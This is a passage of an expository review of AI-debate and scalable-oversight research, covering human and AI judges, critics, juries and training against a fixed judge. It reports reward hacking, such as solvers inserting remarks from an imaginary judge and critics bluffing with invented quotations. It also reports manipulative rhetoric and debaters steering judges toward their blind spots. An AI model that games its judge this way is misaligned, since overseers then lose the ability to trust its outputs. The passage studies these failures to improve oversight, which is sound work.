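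These figures give debate only modest support. The debate group began below the 50% accuracy expected from coin tosses. Its percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people ending up with the right answer, and 92 coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The consultancy group also started ten percentage points higher, so it had fewer wrong answers to correct. Debate appears to have corrected a common misconception without making its readers reliable judges.

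After the debate, some judges answered questions about a related subject instead of the one the AIs had debated. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the main group. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that people had revised their general belief and not just memorised an answer, but neither group's accuracy was distinguishable from guessing.

The participants' confidence was more informative. Those who had read a debate on the subject they judged gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer who can do without the other verdicts could therefore buy more accurate labels at about 3.6 times the price each. This exchange of quantity for quality makes some oversight affordable, but it works only because these judges had some idea of when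 they were right.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved its accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so the stronger ones had little to gain from the debates, and a skilled opponent could talk them out of a correct answer.

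Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude judges told to hold the true belief became slightly more accurate, while those told to hold the false one fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, which suggests that both groups found support in the debate for what they had been told. But the prompt had told judges to answer from an assigned viewpoint and also to abandon it for sufficiently good reasons. Judges that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat its own mistake.

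### Several judges instead of one

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. Carro and colleagues applied this idea by sorting their human verdicts into groups afterwards. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident people's votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

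These were the largest gains in the study, but voting exaggerates them. A majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common, so a group of mostly mistaken people starts out less accurate than its members are individually. A fairer comparison is with single judges, who reached 61.3% after a debate. Voting added about one point to that and weighted voting about four, but each verdict took several people's time. An equal comparison would have to give a single judge as much time as the whole group used.

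Discussion did not improve accuracy. In another condition, groups of two to four people read the debate, then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, though this could be chance, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Discussion with two AIs, one arguing for each statement, changed accuracy only slightly, and this could also be chance.

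Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. In groups that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Irving and colleagues based debate on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues suggest that this result could challenge that hope, but the judges with false beliefs may simply have followed their instructions more firmly.

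Panels of seven judges did better when the judges came from different models and had different assigned personalities. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and lone judges were more likely to correct a mistake than to adopt one. Seven copies of the same model were no more accurate than one. Because the experiment changed the models and the personalities together, we can't tell which helped, but the result is consistent with the rule that a vote cannot correct mistakes that most of the voters share.

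### Rhetoric that works for either side

A judge who can check a claim may still be swayed by how someone presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. Two AIs argued over which of two suspects was guilty, and 369 people who had not read the story each judged one debate.

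The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways. Some versions used anchoring, which makes an early claim stick in the reader's mind. Others were padded with an extra reason, contained logical fallacies, or used technical and legal jargon. The side with the rewritten speeches sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The facts of the case stayed the same, so the rewriting should have made no difference if only the truth mattered to the judges.

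The technique moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues define this figure as half the difference between the probability that people choose a given side when that side uses the technique and the probability that they choose it when the other side does. Switching the technique from one debater to the other therefore changed the chance of winning by about 17 points. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised accuracy by 16 points. The two effects are similar in size, but the tasks differ too much to subtract one from the other.

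The evidence supports an effect only for the four techniques taken together. Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each could be due to chance because relatively few people saw each technique.

The design probably made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if it moved at least one of them towards the rewritten side and none away from it. This selects for persuasive rhetoric, much as training on a judge's verdicts might, so the test is less typical of today's debaters and perhaps more typical of future ones.

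More importantly, the opponent could not reply to the manipulation, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate. No opponent pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon, and debate relies on such replies. When asked whether debate would reward manipulation, the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* said that the other debater has to expose it and that judges could refuse to credit debaters who argue in bad faith. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques influence judges when nobody objects. A second version, in which opponents see the rewritten speeches and can respond, would be needed to find out how much of the 8.6 points remains.

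Rhetoric does not inherently favour lies, because an honest debater can use it too. If both sides use it equally well, the effects may cancel out. But a developer would then be rewarding both AIs for padding and jargon, and the judge would have to read through more of it to reach the evidence.

### Whether the assistant knows better

An answer key can show that a critic is better than the judge on code and logic puzzles, but there may be no such key for the work people most want help with. For instance, Carlsmith's plan to have AIs do alignment research depends on people telling good research from bad, and an assistant can help them do that only if it has some advantage over them.

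*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AIs can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 model-written proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. An AI gets a pair right if it prefers the one the researcher scored higher.

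The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, which is too much to rank the models reliably. But strength on other tasks did not guarantee a good score on this one.

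Some of the errors looked superficial. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals came from the same question, they scored 17 points higher when that question was hidden. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer.

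On these figures, an assistant would fail the test that separated useful critics from useless ones. A researcher who adopted Fable 5's preferences would agree with other researchers less often than before. A less experienced judge might still benefit, since a judge who can only guess is right half the time.

The researchers' verdicts were not very reliable either. Before discussion, they agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for revised scores in which the researchers had strong confidence, and the 77% depends on also leaving out close cases. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal in the first round. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

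The test also cannot identify an assistant that judges research better than people do. A model that correctly rated a proposal as promising would lose a point if the researchers disliked it, and only the outcome of the research could show whose rating was right.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured performance by outcomes. They gave AIs and human experts eight machine-learning problems, each with a numerical score. The AI or expert chose experiments, a separate AI ran them on a single processor, and the results guided the next choice. If an expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a score and an AI needs 10, the AI has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert on each problem (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much.

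So an AI can already choose experiments better than good researchers when the results come back quickly as a number. A judge least needs its advice in these cases, because the judge can see from the number whose experiment worked. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar division in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. An assistant might therefore be useful for checking a proposal's design but of little use for deciding whether the research is worth doing.

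A model that scores poorly at judging whole proposals may still write useful critiques, since it might spot a flawed control group without being able to say which of two proposals is better. Discussion between researchers helped partly because one noticed that the other had misread a proposal. An assistant could catch such misreadings without any taste in research. Nobody has yet measured whether these critiques make researchers' verdicts match project outcomes more closely.

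### Testing an objection

The clinic manager still has to decide which of the faults a critic reports are real. If 20 of 100 programs are bad, a critic might report faults in 70% of the bad programs and 20% of the good ones. If she always follows that critic, she accepts 6 bad programs and rejects 16 good ones, so 22 of her verdicts are wrong, compared with 20 when she works alone.

Now suppose she tests each report and correctly dismisses three quarters of the false ones. Her wrong verdicts fall to 10 in 100. If she also mistakenly dismisses half of the true reports, her wrong verdicts rise to 17 in 100, and most of the benefit is lost. If she can't tell true reports from false ones and dismisses half of each, she gets 21 in 100 wrong and would have done better without the critic. She also has to fit the tests into the same six hours.

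Her new skill is therefore testing a specific claim, which takes more than willingness. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases where the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, and the judge first accepted it but changed its mind after the full debate. The judge had often made up its own counterexample and got the arithmetic wrong. It was checking, as instructed, but not well enough to justify overruling two stronger models that were right in these cases.

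The judge also needs to know whether the critic is worth her time. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test whether a critic classifies better than the judge, and whether the judge will check what it reports, before they rely on it. Both tests are easy to run on programming problems with known answers. On research proposals, Baig and colleagues needed ten specialists and two rounds of scoring to get labels that other specialists would accept about three times in four. If nobody can build a good answer key, developers can't establish that the critic classifies better than the judge, and she has to decide how far to trust it by other means.

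The double-booking fault is a favourable case because the manager can run a simple trial to check whether it exists. She has no comparable way to check a critic's claim that a research question is unimportant.

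## Whether gains survive training against the judge

Debate without training can show that a judge handles a model's usual outputs well, but training the model on the judge's verdicts changes which outputs are usual. Suppose a judge accepts 75% of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and 1 solution in 1,000 contains a sentence that makes the judge accept any solution. A developer who tests the judge on 1,000 solutions will hardly notice the sentence's effect. But suppose an accepted solution earns a reward of 1, and each round of training makes a kind of solution more common in proportion to its average reward. Solutions with the sentence earn 1 and the rest average 0.75, so the odds that a solution contains the sentence grow by a third each round. Half of the solutions contain it after 24 rounds, and 99% do after 40. By then the model earns nearly full reward whether or not it solves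 the problem.

Irving's Go program, which uses tricks that work only on a weak opponent, goes wrong in the same way. The opponent misses the same kinds of threat in every game, so the program's results keep improving while its play gets worse. Irving told 80,000 Hours that anyone who optimises against a reward for long enough will find the difference between that reward and true performance.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

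judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias includes a preference for long or flattering answers. A model can learn to exploit bias because the same tricks raise its score every time, whereas noise averages out over many outputs. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls.

In a post about their debate-training study, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. A critic might do so, because it improves along with the solver during training and is rewarded for exposing the solver's tricks.

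### A solver, a critic and a judge that never changes

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested trained debaters on stories that the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem and let the solver choose its own answer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics and kept half of the problems for testing. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was kept fixed and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

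One model played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right, and the votes set the rewards, *r* for the solver and 1 − *r* for the critic. The baseline had no critic, and the judge read only the solution. Another run based the reward on the answer key.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

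MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the solver then learns tricks that make the judge accept 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.29, although the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.92.

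### Accuracy that lasts

The baseline followed this pattern, with reward rising throughout, the judge's MCC falling steadily, and accuracy on the test problems peaking and then declining. The solver had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of a nonexistent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

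In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was already typed. It assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because she may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point while she works through the pile. The judge accepted the solution, which included remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean.

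Under debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near that peak. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that sum to 8 and depend on the same three positive numbers. The solver answered about 15.86, assuming that one of the quantities could be as small as 3.62. The critic replied that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge worked through the equation and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough that the answer would have looked plausible to anyone who did not check this step. In another debate, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself, but the judge checked the algebra and accepted it.

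The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the baseline and the ground-truth run that debate closes. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward, so

performance gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

Debate thus closed nearly half of a small gap, or about two more right answers in 100. That share is uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and 64% if the ground-truth peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its own interval. The ground-truth peak also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics are overconfident because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent.

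The more important result is that accuracy lasted with debate. To stop the baseline at its peak, a developer has to know when accuracy begins to fall, and the reward can't show this because it is still rising. Someone who trains a model to summarise long documents or do open-ended research has no answer key to check against, and could easily train far past the peak. Stopping late loses much less accuracy with debate. Comparing the two peaks therefore favours the baseline, because it assumes that the developer stops at exactly the right moment.

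### A critic that learns to win

The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, and accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whether the solution is right or wrong, every solution receives almost no reward, and the solver has little to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward for any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. Results were similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Two months later, Carro and colleagues still called this exploitation an open challenge.

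The limits also restrict honest critics. A hundred words are enough to explain how two patients can book the same slot at the clinic, but may be too few to explain a fault that depends on several distant parts of the program. A judge is also least likely to find such faults alone.

Instructions did little to keep the critic honest. The usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also raised minor objections, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

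Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about a dishonest critic, whose role they compare to that of a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. After training, only the solver's first answer matters, and developers can discard the critic. But the critic's dishonesty is harmless only if the judge sees through it, and the word limits suggest that this judge often missed it.

In a separate experiment with the answer key, the researchers kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict instead, it improved only slowly. Some of the difficulty had moved from finding errors to communicating them, and making a critic better at finding errors does not necessarily help with that.

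### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The baseline solver exploited this judge faster. Debate held up better, and letting the solver answer the critique with a rebuttal improved both the judge's MCC and accuracy further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy the normal judge had achieved without one. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge, because a single critique had already kept its verdicts accurate.

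An extra round can therefore make up for part of a judge's weakness, which is some evidence against the expiry version of the conservation claim. But the transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely saying that the solver had misread the problem. The solver answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, but neither player had learned to debate as the researchers hoped.

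Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could overcome bad intentions by telling the solver to give convincing wrong answers. After enough training, the solver ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. When they told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the solver still improved, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse. They call this a mild test, since a model may give up an instruction much more easily than a goal it has learned.

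### Why two similar experiments gave different results

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

The solver's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack every answer, the judge accepts 30% and 10%. It rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours right answers. If both acceptance rates fell to 2%, the solver would learn nothing from the verdicts.

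Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, on which their starting model and judge already did very well. To leave room for improvement, they limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The DeepMind model still had a lot of mathematics to learn. The length of the critiques may matter just as much. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several times more than 150 words, and DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge when it had no length limit. Both studies therefore indicate that an unrestricted critic is likely to exploit the judge.

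In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a safety research group, imitated training without changing any model. For each of 28 questions about code, logic puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew *n* solutions at random and submitted the one the judge liked best. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N*, the solver submits it with probability

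(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solver submits the judge's top-rated solution 18% of the time and one of its top five 65% of the time. The same method can select the critiques that most damage a solution.

On the coding problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting stronger critiques did not measurably improve accuracy further. A rebuttal helped on code and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Giving the solver the same number of extra words to think with did not explain the gains. A commenter on the post reported that extra critiques helped mainly by making the judge's average score less noisy. Choosing the harshest critique added little in most cases.

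One of the published critiques shows how selection can reward persuasion. The program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two branches of length one, its formula gives 6. The critique gives 4 as the correct answer and calls this a definitive counterexample. The judge's confidence in the program, which had been 59% with a weaker critique, fell to zero. But the correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and the walk then needs four more on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but did so because of a confident miscalculation. A similar critique could have led it to reject a correct program.

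Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a frozen critic is enough, whereas Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with frozen critics matched the baseline or did worse. The methods put different pressures on the judge. Selection can only choose among solutions that the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and spread it to every problem, as happened with the imaginary judge. A frozen critic cannot learn to respond. Kenton and colleagues also found that the ability to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A test that treats each question separately cannot detect this transfer.

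The Arcadia experiment might also have missed a real benefit. Its critics had no private reasoning, so they often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The experiment also had too few questions to detect small effects, and the researchers say their results do not settle whether optimising the critic is useful.

### Whether this is a genuine gain

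Debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, but it also used more compute, and a genuine gain has to hold when compute is equal. Each solution needed a critique, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. To keep the two players stable, the researchers also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to a quarter. Debate therefore took more steps to reach its peak, and a developer with a small budget might do better without it.

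With more training steps, debate overtakes the baseline, whose accuracy is already falling. Even if a developer stopped the baseline at its peak, it would reach only 72.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for debate. Two other ways to help the judge without a critic also failed. Showing it two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Debate requires extra computation only during training, since the finished model answers alone.

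However, the lower learning rate in the debate run might also explain the difference. If the effect of a step is proportional to the learning rate, a whole debate run changes the model about as much as the first quarter of a baseline run of the same length. The baseline's imitation of the judge reached 90% only slightly after that point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a different remedy for reward hacking, tracks the training reward to check that the remedy does more than slow training down. Kenton and colleagues do not report a baseline run at the lower rate, which would be the most direct check.

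Some evidence counts against this explanation. In matches between solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the run. A solver that was still slowly learning to fool the judge would probably have won more and more often against earlier critics. The result is probably a real gain for long training runs on this kind of mathematics. The gain is small if someone has an answer key and can stop the baseline's training in time, and larger otherwise.

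It is less clear whether developers could get the same gain on tasks without an answer key. They might still discover that they needed a word limit, because they could see critiques getting longer and the critic winning nearly every debate. To check whether the solver was improving, they could use a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. *Rubric Dropout* uses such a judge, from a different family of models, and looks for a widening gap between the two judges' scores, which a constant bias in either judge could not produce. But a developer with a stronger judge could also use it to decide when to stop training the baseline, which would remove part of debate's advantage. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger judge to use.

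## When combined remedies achieve more than single ones

A developer without a stronger judge can still use several weaker checks on the same output, and each may catch faults that the others miss. For example, a critic may miss a fault that lies between two parts of a program, while subquestions may expose that fault but miss a mistake inside one part. Recursive debate already combines two remedies by splitting up a question and having AIs argue over which part to pursue. Combining remedies helps less the more often they fail on the same outputs.

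### Two checks and their shared errors

Suppose a debate and a critic-assisted review each accept 20% of bad outputs and reject 10% of good ones, and the developer uses an output only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, the review accepts 20% of the bad outputs that got through the debate, so false acceptance falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But a good output passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so false rejection rises to 19%.

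If the review instead misses 70% of the bad outputs that the debate missed, false acceptance falls only to 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The review is as accurate as before, but it mostly repeats the debate's mistakes. This repetition helps with good outputs. If the review also rejects 70% of the good outputs that the debate rejected, the two checks together reject 13% of good outputs instead of 19%.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection | Wrong verdicts per 100 outputs, 20 of them bad |
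|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 10% | 12 |
| Both of two must approve, independent errors | 4% | 19% | 16 |
| Both of two must approve, shared errors | 14% | 13% | 13 |
| One approval out of two is enough, independent errors | 36% | 1% | 8 |
| Two of three must approve, independent errors | 10% | 3% | 4 |

When 20 in 100 outputs are bad, requiring both checks to approve an output gives more wrong verdicts than using a single check, even if the checks' errors are independent. It would give fewer only if more than 36 in 100 outputs were bad. Requiring both approvals still makes sense for a developer who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad outputs. If accepting a bad output does five times as much harm as refusing a good one, the errors from a single check on 100 outputs do as much harm as 28 wrong refusals, compared with 19 for two independent checks and 24 for two that share errors.

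The vote among three checks lowers both error rates, so it helps whatever the mix of outputs. But it takes three times as much work, so the gain is real only if one judge putting in the same total work would do worse.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* proposes a rule of this kind, which requires approval from both an unaided and an AI-assisted judge. The clinic manager accepts 60% of bad programs alone and 30% with a critic. If these verdicts were independent, only 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of bad programs would pass both. But the same person gives both verdicts, and an honest critic seldom makes her overlook a fault she has already found. She would therefore accept alone nearly every bad program she accepts with the critic, so close to 30% would still pass both.

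With an honest critic, the rule therefore mostly causes more good programs to be rejected. The post suggests the rule for tasks that people feel they can judge competently. On a task far beyond them, an unaided verdict might be no better than chance, and the rule would then reject about half of the good work.

### What training does to a pair of checks

The 4% figure applies to a model that has not been trained against the two checks. During training, a bad output earns the full reward if it fools both checks and nothing if it fools only one. Training therefore pushes the model towards errors that both checks miss, even if nobody designed it to look for them.

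Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are good at the start, and each round of training makes a kind of output more common in proportion to its average reward. With one check, 4 of the 20 bad outputs contain a trick that always works, while good outputs earn 0.9 on average because the check randomly rejects a tenth of them. The ratio of tricks to good outputs starts at 1 to 20 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, so tricks outnumber good outputs after 29 rounds. With two independent checks, the ratio of working tricks to good outputs starts at only 1 to 100, but good outputs earn 0.81 on average, so tricks outnumber them after only 22 rounds.

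The second check made tricks rarer, but it also reduced the reward for good work. If it had never rejected good outputs, the tricks would have needed 44 rounds. The danger would also shrink if the checks always accepted the same kinds of good output, because the model could learn to write those and would gain nothing from tricks. For training, a second check that seldom rejects good work may be more useful than a stricter one.

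Selecting among many outputs can do similar harm without any training. If a developer asks for 50 attempts at a task the model cannot do at all, and each bad output has a 4% chance of passing both independent checks, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern of reward hacking in training and in selection when AI judges had no reference answers. Zhou also gives 1 minus the model's accuracy as the upper limit on the gap between the judge's score and the truth. Shared errors therefore matter most on the tasks the model does worst, since a model that is right 30% of the time can gain up to 70 points by fooling its judges, while one that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10.

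### Judges that are wrong about the same things

Different AI models might make different mistakes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models from four families as judges of 64,824 solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the reference answer and had to label the solution correct or incorrect. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The study then took majority votes from all ten possible three-model juries drawn from the five best judges.

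The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone. The standard error is about 0.12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The worst jury did slightly worse than Phi-4. If the three members of the best jury had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time. Each jury verdict also requires running three models.

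Laddha and colleagues explain the flat scores by shared errors. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

If the judges' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and averaging the judges' verdicts divides the variance by the number of judges. If instead each judge misses 20% of bad outputs, and any second judge misses 70% of the ones the first missed, ρ is 0.625. Averaging a hundred such judges would still leave 63% of the variance of a single one.

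The flat scores may have another cause. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the five best judges all scored between 79.3% and 79.8%. Judges who had the reference answer seem unlikely to each misjudge a fifth of the solutions, so some of these errors may come from the program that decided which solutions were correct, and no jury could have fixed those. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program can misclassify a small fraction of problems, but they do not attribute the flat scores to it.

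They suggest that a jury of models with very different weaknesses might do better. But to choose the models, a developer has to know which cases each one gets wrong, and that requires an answer key. The developer could choose them using tasks with known answers and hope that their errors also differ on other tasks.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that asking a judge for repeated verdicts adds little when its errors are correlated. The order and length of answers influenced stronger judges less, but still influenced them, so replacing every judge with a stronger one would not remove these shared biases. The paper recommends that anyone reporting results from AI judges also estimate how correlated the judges' errors are.

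Letting the judges discuss their verdicts did not help in *SLMJURY*. In seven further tests, three models gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds and then voted if they still disagreed. Every group did worse than its strongest member alone. Laddha and colleagues think that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a model that had been right. These models were trying to agree, unlike opponents in a debate before a judge, so the result is only weak evidence about that kind of debate.

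### Juries and blind spots

Human judges share mistakes too. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. A jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if the members share a bias, combining their verdicts can make matters worse.

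Suppose people are right 80% of the time about nine claims in ten, and 30% of the time about the tenth, which touches on a common misconception. A single judge is then right 75% of the time overall, and the majority of a seven-person jury is right 88% of the time. Now suppose a dishonest debater learns to steer every debate to a claim of the tenth kind. The single judge is now right 30% of the time and the jury 13%, even though an experiment with ordinary claims would have found the jury more accurate.

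Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) consider it crucial for judges to be reliable about the claims an adversary can reach. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' own study argued for fixed statements and could not choose such claims, so the study's voting results describe average cases.

Jurors may share a susceptibility to the manipulative rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested, which moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. If it had the same effect on each of seven jurors who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, the side using it would win 68% of the time, compared with about 59% with a single judge. Choosing jurors who resist such rhetoric might help, but someone would first have to identify them.

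### Errors that nobody can locate

If developers cannot find judges without shared errors, they can try to design a debate that tolerates those errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of the questions that a debate might ask them, and that nobody knows which ones. One AI, Alice, argues for a claim, and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total. If both AIs have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors within that limit.

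For instance, if there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overrule up to ten answers. He can defeat any argument that rests on a single answer. But if Alice's claim follows from a majority of 25 separate studies, each corresponding to one question, he would have to overrule 13 answers, which is more than his limit allows.

Bob's full list of questions could be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to overrule each question as it comes up. The developer restores Cliff to the same saved state before each question so his answers stay consistent, and samples questions to check that he does not overrule too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

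The limit ε also depends on which questions are included. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask them questions almost entirely from that 1%. A developer can watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but it is harder to know how often people answer those questions wrongly.

In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without ground truth. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes check the human answers. He added that developers could raise ε until the AI stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, but conceded that this method sets ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

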